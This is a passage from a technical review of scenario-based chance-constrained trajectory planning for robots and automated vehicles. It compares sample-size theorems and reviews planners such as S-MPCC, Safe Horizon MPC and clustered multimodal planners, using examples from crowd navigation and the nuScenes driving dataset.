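\Pr\nolimits^{N}\bigl(V(x^*)>\varepsilon\bigr)\;\le\;2^{n_b}\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i},
$$

where d now counts only the continuous variables. The factor looks ruinous, but the binomial sum shrinks exponentially as N grows, so N has to rise only in proportion to $n_b$. In the simple formula from the convex case, the factor adds $n_b\ln 2$ to the bracket:

$$
N\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Bigl(d+\ln\frac1\beta+n_b\ln 2\Bigr).
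$$

Each binary variable therefore adds about 28 scenarios to the number required at ε = 0.05, or somewhat fewer if the planner evaluates the sum exactly. The planner with 20 continuous variables and β = 10⁻⁶ needs 962 scenarios, and adding ten binary variables raises this to 1,168. Choosing a side separately for each of four pedestrians at each of 20 steps requires 160 binary variables and 3,610 scenarios. An older approach instead bounds the number of support scenarios by $(d+1)2^{n_b}-1$, which makes N grow exponentially with the number of binary variables.

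The bound holds only if the planner chooses the same side in every scenario. That can be a severe restriction when predictions are multimodal. If a pedestrian either crosses early or waits at the kerb, a good path may go behind the pedestrian in the first case and in front in the second. The planner could give each scenario its own binary variable, but $n_b$ would then grow with N. Each new scenario would double the factor in front of the sum and reduce the sum itself by at most 5%, so the bound would never become useful. De Groot and colleagues also consider such programs hard to solve in real time.

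### A bound that does not need convexity

The 2018 theorem of Campi and colleagues applies to any fixed rule that turns a set of scenarios into a plan satisfying all of them. The rule can be an exact optimisation or a numerical solver that stops at a decent solution. This matters for vehicles because fast solvers for non-convex problems usually find a local optimum, the best plan among similar plans.

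After solving the problem, the planner looks for a small group of scenarios that would have produced the same plan without the rest. If the group has n members, then with confidence 1 − β the risk is at most

$$
\varepsilon(n)=1-\left(\frac{\beta}{N\binom{N}{n}}\right)^{\frac{1}{N-n}} .
$$

The proof starts with any group of n scenarios and the plan that this group produces alone. If the plan has a risk above ε(n), the probability that it satisfies the other N − n scenarios is at most $(1-\varepsilon(n))^{N-n}$. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ such groups, and n ranges from 0 to N − 1. The formula sets ε(n) so that the groups of each size contribute β/N, for a total of β.

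De Groot and colleagues use this formula with n = 9, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, which gives their 1,237 scenarios. In logarithms, the condition is

$$
\frac{\ln(1/\beta)+\ln N+\ln\binom{N}{9}}{N-9}\le-\ln(0.95)=0.05129 .
$$

For N = 1,237 the numerator is 4.61 + 7.12 + 51.25 = 62.98, and the quotient is 0.05129, just under the limit. For N = 1,236 the quotient is 0.05132, which is just over the limit. About four fifths of the numerator comes from the number of possible groups. The convex theorem with nine variables needs only 344 scenarios. Its proof relies on exactly one group being able to support the plan, whereas the general proof adds up the probabilities for all groups.

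A more recent theorem recovers most of the difference. Garatti (2024), in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, shows that the wait-and-judge results, which base the risk limit on the observed number of support scenarios, remain valid without convexity. Gallo and colleagues give the resulting equation, which is the convex one with N in place of N + 1 and a sum that stops one term earlier. The three theorems compare as follows for ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01.

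| Theorem | Smallest N | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | 344 | Convex problem with nine variables |
| Wait-and-judge without convexity | 459 | Optimal plan with at most nine support scenarios |
| General theorem of 2018 | 1,237 | Any fixed rule, at most nine support scenarios |

The result in the middle row, as Gallo and colleagues state it, applies to the optimal solution, which a planner with a few milliseconds may not find.

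The general theorem is most useful when the number of support scenarios could be large but turns out to be small. Campi and colleagues tested it on a system with eight successive control inputs, each a whole number from −5 to 5, and 1,000 sampled versions of the system's uncertain dynamics. Before the problem is solved, the theory guarantees only that there are at most 511 support scenarios, which is too many to give a useful risk limit. The solution had only three support scenarios, which gives a limit of 3.9% with β = 10⁻⁶. In 100 repetitions, the number stayed between three and seven, and the true risk was always below the corresponding limit.

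A greedy search found the three scenarios. It removes each scenario in turn, solves the problem again, and puts the scenario back only if the solution changes. This takes N additional optimisations. A robot with 1,237 scenarios and 50 milliseconds per plan would have about 0.04 milliseconds for each optimisation.

### Half-planes and safe polygons

Most real-time planners avoid both the binary variables and the greedy search by simplifying the geometry. de Groot, Brito and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Trajectory Optimization in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, replace each disc that the robot must avoid with a half-plane. Their planner, S-MPCC (scenario-based model predictive contouring control), starts from the position $\hat p$ that the previous plan assigned to the robot at a given time step. For a sampled obstacle position $\delta_i$, it requires

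$$
a_i^{\top}p\le a_i^{\top}\delta_i-r,\qquad a_i=\frac{\delta_i-\hat p}{\lVert\delta_i-\hat p\rVert}.
$$

The unit vector $a_i$ points from the robot's old position to the obstacle. The boundary is the line perpendicular to $a_i$ that touches the near side of the disc. If the old position is (0, 0), the sampled pedestrian is at (3, 4) and r = 0.625 m, the constraint is 0.6x + 0.8y ≤ 4.375. The robot may come as close as 0.625 m to the pedestrian, but it may not cross the line, even where the space beyond it is free.

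The half-plane excludes the whole disc, so a plan that satisfies it also avoids the obstacle, and the risk guarantee carries over. However, the planner can no longer use the free space behind the pedestrian or choose which side to pass on. If the previous plan passed on the left, the half-planes keep the next plan on the left, even if the right has since become better. A robot with this planner would also never find a free doorway elsewhere in the wall, because the planner searches only near the last plan. This restriction keeps the number of support scenarios small.

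The half-planes for one time step intersect in a convex polygon. Most of their boundaries do not touch the polygon, so the planner can drop those half-planes without changing the problem. The number of edges is an upper limit on the number of support scenarios for that step, because only scenarios that form an edge can influence the plan. The planner can count the edges before optimising. The full planning problem is still non-convex because the equations for a turning robot are nonlinear, so S-MPCC relies on the general theorem.

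For Gaussian predictions, S-MPCC works as follows.

1. Before the robot sets off, the designer allows a risk of 1.11% at each time step, the probability that a two-dimensional Gaussian falls outside its three-sigma contour. With β = 10⁻⁶, at most 20 support scenarios and 50 outliers to discard, the planner needs about 53,050 samples per step.
2. The planner draws these samples from a standard Gaussian in advance and prunes those near the centre, which never form an edge of the polygon. About 95% disappear.
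3. While driving, it shifts and stretches the remaining samples to match the predicted mean and spread of each pedestrian at each step. It keeps the 200 closest to the robot and discards the 50 of these that lie farthest from the pedestrian's mean position.
4. It builds half-planes from the other 150, adds four that enclose the robot's workspace, and finds the polygon by walking along its edges from corner to corner.
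5. It optimises the plan within the polygons, one for each of 15 steps, and applies the first command.

Most of the required samples are needed because outliers are discarded. Without discarding, the formula for ε(n) gives about 15,600 samples. As in the convex case, the bound has to cover every possible choice of outliers, which adds an extremely large factor when there are 50 of them. De Groot and colleagues call this bound conservative and note that removing 50 scenarios at random would not need this factor. But random removal would seldom eliminate the extreme samples that restrict the robot.

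The proof for S-MPCC assumes independent samples at each step, but the algorithm uses the same batch for all steps and for successive plans. Reusing the batch keeps the constraints steady from one plan to the next. However, an unlucky batch stays in use, and the previous plan, around which the planner draws the half-planes, already depends on the samples.

### Dividing the risk over steps and obstacles

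S-MPCC limits the risk at each step separately, so its guarantee doesn't directly limit the risk of the whole plan. Boole's inequality connects the two. It states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities:

$$
\Pr(\text{collision at any step})\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(\text{collision at step }t).
$$

The union bound holds whether or not the events are related, so a planner can keep the risk for the whole plan to at most 5% by allowing 5%/20 = 0.25% at each of 20 steps. If the planner also treats eight obstacles separately, there are 160 step-obstacle pairs, and each may have a risk of only 0.03125%.

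For a Gaussian obstacle and a half-plane, the required margin is 1.645 standard deviations at 5% risk, 2.81 at 0.25%, and 3.42 at 0.03125%. If the standard deviation is 0.3 m, reducing the risk from 5% to 0.03125% increases the margin from 0.49 m to 1.03 m, so a robot passing between two pedestrians needs a gap more than a metre wider. Reducing the risk also requires more samples. According to de Groot and colleagues, S-MPCC needs 75,946 samples per step at 0.25%, and the same calculation gives about 755,000 at 0.03125%.

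Most of this extra caution is unnecessary, because the sum counts a future ten times if it causes collisions at ten successive steps. Finer time steps make this worse, since splitting the same plan into 40 steps instead of 20 roughly doubles the sum while the risk stays roughly the same.

Risk allocation reduces the conservatism by giving more of the 5% total risk to the steps where the robot comes close to someone. If only two of 20 steps are dangerous, each can have a risk of almost 2.5% instead of 0.25%. The planner still uses Boole's inequality to bound the total, so it doesn't account for the overlap between the two steps' risks.

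### Sampling whole trajectories

Safe Horizon MPC, a 2023 planner by De Groot and colleagues, avoids Boole's inequality by sampling whole futures instead of separate positions for each step. The theorem therefore bounds the joint risk directly.

The designer sets ε, β and a limit on the number of support scenarios, and computes N before the robot starts. A limit of nine gives the 1,237 scenarios from above. The robot then repeats the following cycle every 50 milliseconds.

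1. It draws 1,237 scenarios from the prediction model.
2. It replaces the sampled obstacles with half-planes around the previous plan. For each time step and each disc that covers the robot, it reduces thousands of half-planes to a polygon with at most 20 edges. This usually takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.
3. It improves the plan in at most 15 iterations. Each one replaces the nonlinear vehicle model with a linear approximation and solves the resulting convex problem, a technique known as sequential quadratic programming.
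4. After each iteration it adds the scenarios with active constraints to a running list. It may also remove some restrictive scenarios.
5. If the list stays within the limit, the robot applies the first command of the final plan.

The half-planes depend on the previous plan, which may run through a newly sampled obstacle. If it does, the planner first shifts the plan at right angles to the robot's motion until it clears the obstacle. If that fails, the planner uses a slower method to find a feasible starting point.

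Active constraints could not identify the support scenarios in the doorway example, but they can here because each iteration solves a convex problem. Removing a scenario that has no active constraint in any iteration would leave every iteration, and so the final plan, unchanged. The running list therefore contains every scenario that affected the final plan, and perhaps some that changed only an intermediate iteration.

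De Groot and colleagues compared this list with the group found by the greedy search in 250 small problems in which a robot had to stay on one side of an obstacle. The list was longer in eight problems and shorter in one. It can be shorter because the greedy search does not always find the smallest group. With 1,000 scenarios, finding the list took about 13% of the greedy search's computing time.

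Fixing the direction of each half-plane in advance, for example towards the pedestrian's mean predicted position, could make the count easier still. The uncertainty would then only shift each constraint without changing its shape, which is the class of problems Gallo and colleagues study. Both planners fall outside this class because the directions of their half-planes depend on the sampled obstacle. With fixed directions, exactly one scenario would be the strictest for each pedestrian and step, so the planner could find these scenarios by sorting and count the distinct ones before solving anything. For four pedestrians and 20 steps, there could be at most 80. The resulting limit would cover any plan that satisfies the constraints, even one from a solver that stopped early. However, the count would include scenarios for pedestrians the robot never comes near.

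### When there are too many support scenarios

The limit of nine is a guess that de Groot and colleagues based on experience. By the theorem, the probability that a plan has at most nine support scenarios and a risk above 5% is no more than 1%. If the running list reaches ten, the 5% risk limit no longer applies. The formula for ε(n) then gives a looser limit of 5.4% for ten support scenarios and 8.8% for twenty.

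Safe Horizon MPC then falls back on an earlier iteration that satisfied all constraints while the list was still short enough. If there is none, the robot slows down. De Groot and colleagues argue that the guarantee covers the earlier iteration because a solver with a fixed, smaller number of iterations would have returned the same plan. But the planner chooses where to stop after seeing the scenarios, so a strict calculation must allow for all 15 possible stopping points. Dividing β by 15 does this and requires about 60 extra scenarios.

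The list may be long for two reasons. There may be no plan with a risk below 5%, in which case slowing down is the best response. Or a safe plan may exist that the planner missed because of its particular limit and sample size. De Groot and colleagues suggest solving again with more scenarios or running several programs in parallel, but leave both to future work. Either would require a smaller β for each attempt.

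De Groot and colleagues set the limit on support scenarios high enough that the planner rarely exceeds it, which makes most plans more cautious than necessary. A plan with three support scenarios among 1,237 has a risk bound of 2.5%, half the allowed 5%. The general theorem they used to choose the number of scenarios, N, adds to the caution. With nine support scenarios, the newer wait-and-judge theorem would lower the risk bound from 5% to 1.9%, assuming the solver found the optimal plan. The general theorem therefore accounts for part of the gap between the allowed 5% and the risk of about 1% that they measured, and a planner with a sharper theorem could draw fewer scenarios.

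### Scenarios that block every plan

Under an unbounded distribution such as a Gaussian, a single sampled scenario can rule out every plan. Suppose that one scenario in a thousand leaves the robot with no feasible plan. This probability is far below the allowed risk of 5%, so a planner that could compute it exactly would ignore such scenarios. But the probability that at least one of 1,237 samples is such a scenario is 1 − 0.999¹²³⁷, or 71%. The scenario program would have no solution in most cycles, and a larger N, which ought to make the robot safer, would make this happen more often.

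Safe Horizon MPC removes such scenarios from the program. It also removes some of the active ones to lower the cost. Formally, each scenario has a binary variable $\xi_i$, and its constraint becomes

$$
g(x,\delta_i)\le M\xi_i ,
$$

where g is the original collision constraint, which requires g ≤ 0. If $\xi_i=1$, the constraint has no effect. The planner doesn't have to optimise over these variables, because a simple rule decides which scenarios to remove, and the formula serves only to bring removal under the general theorem.

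A removed scenario is always a support scenario because the binary variables are part of the solution, and without that scenario there would be no removal to record. Removing scenarios can also add new support scenarios. If two scenarios constrain a plan and the planner removes both, two others may then constrain it, which raises the number of support scenarios from two to four. In the example with the robot that stays on one side of an obstacle, de Groot and colleagues needed 290 scenarios without removal and 1,250 with 20 removed, for ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁶.

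The crowd experiments allow one removal, which counts towards the limit of nine. Removing a single outlier makes successive plans more consistent, because the most extreme of 1,237 samples changes a lot from one draw to the next. The planner has to remove every scenario that makes the program infeasible, however many there are. If these removals push the count above nine, the 5% guarantee no longer holds and the robot slows down. *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup* (Garatti and Campi, 2023) develops an alternative that relaxes constraints instead of deleting scenarios.

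### Learning the sample size while driving

A robot solves nearly the same problem thousands of times, so it can learn from past plans how many scenarios it needs. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* replaces d in the Beta distribution of the risk with θ, an effective number of support scenarios that need not be an integer. After each plan, the algorithm does the following.

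1. It measures the plan's true risk v under the prediction model and stores v together with the sample size N.
2. It finds the value of θ that makes all the stored risks most probable.
3. It computes the smallest N for which the Beta distribution with this θ keeps the risk below ε with probability 1 − β, and uses this N for the next plan.

All the method's tests use ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, which give 22 scenarios for θ = 1 and 38 for θ = 2. The algorithm doesn't have to count support scenarios. It can also lower N again, unlike methods that only add scenarios until a plan is good enough.

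Berger and Jungers, who developed the method, prove that for problems with a fixed number of support scenarios, θ converges to that number and N ends up at most one away from the best possible value. For other problems they rely on simulations. One simulation uses the earlier non-convex example of a path past two square obstacles, here with 100 points and so 200 variables. Over 100 repetitions, the risk stayed below 10% in at least 90% of the plans, as required. This also held when the obstacles drifted from step to step and the algorithm gave more weight to recent plans.

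The method failed on another problem, which has 400 variables. The number of support scenarios varied too widely from draw to draw for a single θ to describe, and the risk exceeded 10% more often than allowed. Berger and Jungers cannot yet detect such problems. In traffic, the number of support scenarios could jump whenever a new pedestrian appears, and the robot would detect the change only from the plans it had already made.

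The algorithm also requires the risk of every plan, which must be estimated by sampling if no formula is available. In the 400-variable tests, Berger and Jungers drew 10,000 extra samples per plan to measure the risk to within 2.5 percentage points. Checking samples against a finished plan takes much less time than optimising a plan against them, so the extra sampling can be worthwhile when the optimisation is slow. Their analysis of the sample size does not include these extra samples.

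## Conservatism in constructed examples and single planned trajectories

De Groot and colleagues allowed their robot a risk of 5% and measured about 1%. This gap alone is not enough to tell whether the robot could have driven better. That requires giving two planners the same scene and predictions and comparing their plans. Ahn and colleagues did this for multimodal predictions. Their baseline was the classical scenario program, here a mixed-integer program that uses the same binary choice of side for all samples of an obstacle at each time step.

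### An obstacle that is never in the middle

Their smallest example has one dimension and one time step. The ego vehicle must choose a position y on a line, as close to 0 as possible, while staying at least 0.1 away from an obstacle at X. X follows a mixture of two uniform distributions, one below −1 and one above 1. The best plan is therefore y = 0, which has no cost and no risk.

The classical scenario program is

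$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{y,\,z_1,\,z_2}\quad & |y|\\
\text{subject to}\quad & y+M(1-z_1)\ge X_i+0.1,\\
& -y+M(1-z_2)\ge -X_i+0.1 \qquad\text{for } i=1,\dots,N,\\
& z_1+z_2\ge 1,\quad z_1,z_2\in\{0,1\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Setting $z_1=1$ keeps the vehicle to the right of every sample, and $z_2=1$ keeps it to the left. The position y = 0 is to the right of some samples and to the left of others, so neither setting allows it. If the samples extend from −c to c, the vehicle has to go to c + 0.1 or −(c + 0.1), and c can be arbitrarily large. Separate binary variables for each sample would allow y = 0, but the $2^{n_b}$ bound does not cover them.

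In an invented example, most of the loss comes from the shared choice of side. Suppose the obstacle is equally likely to be on either side, with its position uniformly distributed over −3 to −1 or 1 to 3. With 117 samples, the program places the vehicle about 3.05 from the origin on average. A planner that knew the distribution exactly, but still had to choose one side for all outcomes, could ignore the outermost 5% and stop at 2.9. The shared choice therefore accounts for 2.9 of the 3.05, and avoiding the most extreme samples accounts for only 0.15.

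This loss is not visible in the risk figures. The classical plan fails only if the new obstacle position is more extreme than all the samples on the chosen side, so with 117 samples its mean risk is at most 2/118, or 1.7%. The plan y = 0 is better and has zero risk, so the conservatism here does not come from an unused risk allowance.

For a risk level of 5% and β = 0.01, Ahn and colleagues require N ≥ 190.6. The problem has one continuous and two binary variables, so the bound is $4\times0.95^N\le0.01$, and the smallest N that satisfies it is 117. Their figure fits an explicit formula that is sufficient but not necessary:

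$$
N\ge\frac{1.59}{\varepsilon}\Bigl(d-1+n_b\ln2+\ln\frac1\beta\Bigr),
$$

where 1.59 is a rounded value. More than a third of their samples are therefore slack in the formula. The extra samples push c outwards a little, but the vehicle would have to leave the middle with either number.

### Separating the samples into clusters

Ahn and colleagues fix the problem in this example by sorting the samples into a left and a right cluster. They enclose each cluster's obstacles in an interval and require the vehicle to stay out of both intervals. This leaves the middle free, and the planner returns y = 0.

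The same procedure works for traffic.

1. The planner sorts the predicted trajectories of each vehicle into clusters, one for each mode. It can use the k-means algorithm, which groups nearby points, on the positions at the last time step, where the modes are usually farthest apart. Some forecasting networks label each trajectory with its mode, which makes this unnecessary.
2. For each cluster and time step, the planner fits a polygon around all the sampled obstacles. The directions of its sides are fixed in advance, so the planner only has to find the farthest obstacle corner in each direction.
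3. It then solves a mixed-integer program that keeps the ego vehicle outside every polygon, with a separate choice of side for each one.

The guarantee now concerns the polygons instead of the plan. Fitting them is a convex problem with one variable for each side of a polygon and no binary variables. With high confidence, a new obstacle trajectory stays inside the polygons of its cluster with the required probability, so the guarantee holds for any plan that avoids the polygons, even if the optimiser stops at a mediocre one. The number of samples no longer depends on the number of binary variables. The theorem requires the clustering rule to be chosen before the samples are drawn. A network's own labels satisfy this condition, but k-means satisfies it only approximately because it derives its groups from the samples.

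The planner needs more samples for this. In the small example, Ahn and colleagues divide both ε and β equally between the clusters, which gives 400.6 samples per cluster. Inverting the bound exactly gives 294. Even 294 is more than necessary if the planner samples each cluster separately, because the obstacle can only be in one of them. If the risk is at most 5% when the obstacle is on the left and at most 5% when it is on the right, the total is at most 5%, whatever the probabilities of the two sides. Only β then has to be divided, and 146 samples per cluster are enough.

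### A lane change with two possible gaps

The first traffic test by Ahn and colleagues is a lane change. A truck in the target lane may either brake or accelerate. The ego vehicle must reach that lane within ten time steps while getting as far forward as possible. It follows a linear model in which acceleration directly changes its forward and sideways speed, within limits. The allowed risk is 5%, with β = 0.001. After planning, they drew 100,000 new truck trajectories from the same distribution and counted how many collided with each plan.

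| | Classical scenario program | Clustered planner |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,706 | 5,928 |
| Computation time | 4.20 s | 0.18 s |
| Cost (lower is better) | −2.08 | −6.79 |
| Share of new trajectories that collide | 0.25% | 3.34% |

With the classical program, the car slows down to change lanes, whereas the clustered planner lets it move into the gap between the braking truck and the accelerating truck, which corresponds to y = 0. The cost has no natural unit, so the difference of 4.71 cannot be converted to metres or seconds. The clustered planner does not always find such a gap. At high initial speeds, for example, it sometimes found no lane change at all.

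The clustered planner is faster despite using more than three times as many samples. The classical program has 40 constraints with binary variables for every sample, or 68,240 in total. The clustered planner condenses all its samples into polygons before the mixed-integer optimisation, which then needs only 80 such constraints. Clustering takes 0.06 seconds, fitting the polygons 0.02 and planning 0.1. These times exclude sampling, which can be slow if the samples come from a neural network.

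The explicit formula again makes both sample counts larger than necessary. Exact inversion reduces the classical program's count from 1,706 to 1,540 and the clustered planner's count per cluster from 2,964 to about 2,550. The classical program's reduction, about 10%, would hardly have changed its plan.

The 3.34% risk is hard to reconcile with the theory. Each cluster has ten polygons with four sides each, and each side touches the most extreme sample in its direction. By the symmetry argument for convex problems, a new trajectory leaves the polygons of its cluster with a mean probability of at most 40/2,965, or about 1.3%, so a plan that avoids the polygons has at most that risk on average. An unlucky set of samples could raise the risk, but the chance of it reaching 3.3% is less than one in a billion. Ahn and colleagues do not comment on the difference. Perhaps the new trajectories came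 from a slightly different distribution than the samples, or the check used a different condition from the planner. The cost and the plotted paths still show that the clustered plan was less conservative, but how much of the allowed 5% risk it used is uncertain.

### An intersection where the car stays put

The second test uses a recorded scene from nuScenes, a dataset of city driving, and predictions from the neural network Trajectron++. The ego vehicle approaches an intersection where two other vehicles will probably turn. The network predicts three modes for one of them, two of which overlap on the road, and a single mode for the other. The horizon is 4 seconds in eight steps, and the allowed risk is 10%, twice that in the lane change.

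Trajectron++ predicts all vehicles together, so both vehicles should need about the same number of samples. Ahn and colleagues therefore divided the 10% unevenly. The vehicle with a single mode received about 1.1 percentage points, and the other vehicle's three modes shared the rest, with less likely modes receiving larger shares. This required 5,941 samples for one vehicle and 5,831 for the other.

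The classical program had no solution, probably because it must choose the same side of every sampled vehicle, and the area behind a vehicle that has turned is a different part of the road from the area behind one that has gone straight. The clustered planner found a plan in 0.14 seconds, and none of 100,000 new predictions collided with it. But the car did not cross the intersection, because the modes of the turning vehicle left no gap between them. Ahn and colleagues had chosen the objective so that the car would stop if the other vehicle did not commit to its turn.

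A plan with no collisions in 100,000 predictions almost certainly has a risk below 0.01%, less than a thousandth of the 10% allowed, but this does not prove that a better plan existed. Suppose that a vehicle blocks the crossing in 12% of futures. Any plan that crosses then has a risk of 12%, which is too high, so even a planner with perfect knowledge of the distribution would wait, with a risk of zero.

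### A planner that assumes Gaussian modes

Finding a plan with a lower objective value within the same risk limit proves that the caution was avoidable. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour, 2025) makes this comparison for intersections of this kind, using Trajectron++ predictions for the nuScenes dataset and an allowed risk of 5%.

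Their planner assumes that the obstacle's position in each mode is Gaussian, so the whole prediction is a Gaussian mixture. The planner avoids the mixture's intractable quantile by handling the modes separately. If mode k has probability $\pi_k$ and the planner accepts a risk $\varepsilon_k$ within that mode, the total risk is

$$
\varepsilon=\sum_k\pi_k\varepsilon_k .
$$

Each mode then contributes an ordinary Gaussian safety margin. The simplest allocation gives every mode the same $\varepsilon_k=\varepsilon$. The planner also makes a separate binary choice of side for each mode, so the vehicle can pass between two modes. To limit the joint risk, the planner uses Boole's inequality to divide the 5% among eight time steps and two vehicles. This leaves 0.31% for each vehicle at each step, which corresponds to a margin of 2.73 standard deviations.

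The means and covariances are estimated from sampled predictions. One version of the planner treats them as exact, and another adds a margin for estimation error. An earlier margin, from Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour, assumed that the error in the mean pointed in the worst possible direction, and the planner found no feasible plan in these scenes with that margin. Ren and colleagues bound the error only in the direction relevant to each constraint, which made the problem feasible. Two other versions limit the conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, and so account for the depth of a collision as well as its probability.

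In the next table, the violation rate is the share of 100,000 new Trajectron++ predictions that broke the constraint.

| Planner | Cost, scene 1 | Violation rate, scene 1 | Cost, scene 2 | Violation rate, scene 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, estimates trusted | −11.04 | 0.045% | −5.99 | 0.334% |
| Gaussian mixture, margin for estimation error | −10.02 | 0.018% | −5.63 | 0.224% |
| Value-at-risk limit, estimates trusted | −9.61 | 0.015% | −5.13 | 0.131% |
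| Value-at-risk limit, margin for estimation error | −8.52 | 0.004% | −4.75 | 0.085% |
| Clustered scenario planner | −1.62 | 0 | −1.47 | 0 |

All four versions have much lower costs than the clustered planner, mainly because the car gets farther along the road. Their violation rates are also far below 5%, so the clustered planner failed to find better plans that existed in these two scenes. Even the least conservative version had a violation rate of at most a fifteenth of the allowed rate. Some of the remaining gap between the actual and allowed rates may come from Boole's inequality, and some may be unavoidable.

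The comparison favours the Gaussian assumption because Trajectron++ outputs its predictions as a Gaussian mixture. If a predictor had skewed or heavy-tailed modes, the margin of 2.73 standard deviations could be too small, whereas the clustered planner's guarantee would still hold. The Gaussian planner was also slower. Three of its versions took up to 1.5 seconds per plan and the most cautious took 4.25 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for the clustered planner in its own nuScenes test.

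Ren and colleagues also fitted a single Gaussian to each vehicle's predictions, and none of the four versions found a feasible plan. A single Gaussian that covers a turning group and a straight-going group also covers the space between them, so it closes the same gap that the shared choice of side does.

### Avoiding every sample, however unlikely

Conservatism can also arise without multimodal predictions. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour tested the scenario approach with two walls whose positions are Gaussian with a single mode. A robot has ten seconds to pass the walls and get as close as possible to a target. With an allowed risk of 5% and 1,259 samples, they solved the problem 100 times and measured each plan's risk on 100,000 new wall positions.

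A planner with the exact means and covariances had a risk of about 4.8% and ended closest to the target. A planner that estimated them from samples and added a margin for the estimation error had a risk of 1% to 2%. The scenario plans had a risk of 0% to 1%, went wider around the walls and ended farthest from the target. The planner with exact knowledge used nearly all of the allowed risk and did better, so the conservatism of the scenario plans was avoidable here, at least for a planner that knows the distribution.

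As the number of samples grew, the estimates became more accurate, so the cost of the planner that uses them fell towards the cost with exact knowledge. The scenario planner's cost rose because its samples included more extreme wall positions. With unlimited samples and none removed, it would become a robust planner that avoids every possible wall position.

This effect explains much of a poor result for the scenario approach in *Recursively Feasible Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control under Gaussian Mixture Model Uncertainty* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The test is to find the smallest x that exceeds a random number with a probability of at least 95%. The number is drawn with equal probability from one of two Gaussians, with means 1 and 10 and a standard deviation of 1. The exact answer is 11.28. The scenario approach requires x to exceed every sample, and the largest of the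 test's 2,000 samples is about 13.2 on average. Clustering the samples does not help, because x still has to exceed all of them and so cannot lie in a gap between clusters.

For β = 0.001, the theory requires only 135 samples for this problem, not 2,000, and the answer would then average about 12.4. A planner that already has 2,000 samples can discard roughly the 70 largest and keep the same guarantee, for an answer of about 11.5. Most of the excess over 11.28 therefore comes from how the test applied the method. The scenario approach was by far the fastest of the six methods, taking 43 microseconds against about a quarter of a second for the Gaussian-mixture methods.

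### A guarantee for every distribution

The difference between 12.4 and 11.28 remains even with the smallest sufficient sample because the bound holds for every distribution, as in the example of the car behind a truck. A planner that assumes a Gaussian can estimate the mean and spread from all its samples and extrapolate to the tail, while the scenario planner has information about the tail only from the few samples that land there.

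For larger problems, the bound also has to allow for as many support scenarios as decision variables. *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox for scenario programs, includes a robot example that is as far from this worst case as the braking truck was. The robot has 20 time steps to get around a wall whose face is uncertain by a few centimetres. The program has 118 decision variables, but only one of the 500 sampled wall positions is a support scenario, because only the outermost wall face matters.

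To certify a risk of 4% in advance with β = 10⁻⁶, the simple formula requires about 6,600 samples. The toolbox certifies the same 4% with 500 samples after counting the support scenarios. The mean risk is only 1/501, or 0.2%, but the robot loses very little because the wall moves by only a few centimetres. The certified risk can therefore be far above the actual risk with negligible loss of performance.

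### Shapes larger than the obstacles

The polygons of the clustered planner cover more road than the sampled vehicles do. The possible positions of a turning car follow a curve, and a rectangle around them also contains corners on either side of the curve, which the planner has to avoid even though no sample reaches them. Ahn and colleagues say that the conservatism of their method depends on how tightly the polygons fit, but with rectangles they always found it less conservative than the classical program. Polygons with more sides would fit better but require more samples, since each side is a variable in the bound. Doubling the sides in the lane change from four to eight would raise the number of samples the formula requires per cluster from 2,964 to about 5,500.

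Enlarged shapes also cause problems for planners that do not use scenarios. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, started from a planner that simplifies the forbidden region around each vehicle to make the optimisation convex. With several vehicles in the scene, the simplified regions left no feasible plan or made the car excessively cautious. Shah and colleagues replaced these regions with the exact one, a rectangle widened by the Gaussian uncertainty. This made the problem non-convex, but their solver could handle it in practice. They do not report how much the enlarged regions reduced performance.

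Splitting the risk among clusters and vehicles has a similar effect, because each part of the scene has to meet a stricter limit. For nine vehicles with one mode each, four-sided polygons, eight steps and an allowed risk of 5%, the formula of Ahn and colleagues requires about 11,500 samples. They could still plan for nine vehicles within half a second. The main obstacle in crowded scenes was getting that many predictions from the network.

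### Predictions too wide to plan around

Even a perfect planner would be cautious if the predictions covered most of the road. Ahn and colleagues attribute the car's failure to cross the intersection to the variability of current predictions. Ren and colleagues (2024) found that Trajectron++ predictions of a vehicle's position 4 seconds ahead varied by up to 28 metres on real intersection data, which is wider than many intersections.

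Shah and colleagues provide some evidence that this spread affects driving. They tested the same planner with two closely related prediction networks, Trajectron++ and HAICU, which can also account for how certain the car is about each road user's type. When the prediction horizon grew from 3 to 8 seconds, the distance the car covered fell from 85% to 43% of a human expert's with Trajectron++, but only from 73% to 68% with HAICU. Measured by entropy, the 8-second predictions of Trajectron++ were spread over an area roughly six times larger than HAICU's. HAICU was no more accurate on these recordings, so narrower predictions alone may have allowed the car to move. The experiment does not completely isolate the effect, because the longer horizon also came with longer time steps.

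All of the single-plan tests assume that the predictor's distribution is correct. They check each plan on new trajectories from the same model that generated the samples used to compute it, so a prediction that is too narrow would make a planner look efficient. The tests also cover only a few scenes, namely one lane change, a handful of intersections and some walls, all with linear vehicle models or linear approximations.

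A single plan also has to allow for everything that the other vehicles might do during the next few seconds, including behaviour that one more second of observation would rule out. In 2024 simulations by Ren and colleagues in the driving simulator CARLA, this was so restrictive that their Gaussian-mixture planner never found a feasible plan at a T-shaped or a star-shaped intersection when it had to plan the entire manoeuvre at the start.

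## Repeated replanning: risk and collisions in closed-loop simulation

Most of a plan's risk lies in its later seconds, which newer plans replace before the vehicle reaches them. How often the vehicle collides depends on how well it can respond when it replans.

### How the risk of plans adds up

Suppose a robot will pass a pedestrian at the kerb in 4 seconds. In each 0.2-second time step, the pedestrian has a 0.25% chance of walking into the robot's path and staying there, which adds up to 4.9% over 20 time steps. A robot that never replanned would collide in 4.9% of cases, just within an allowed risk of 5%. A robot that replans brakes when it sees the pedestrian walk out. If it needs three time steps to stop, it collides only if the pedestrian walks out during the last three, which has a probability of about 0.75%.

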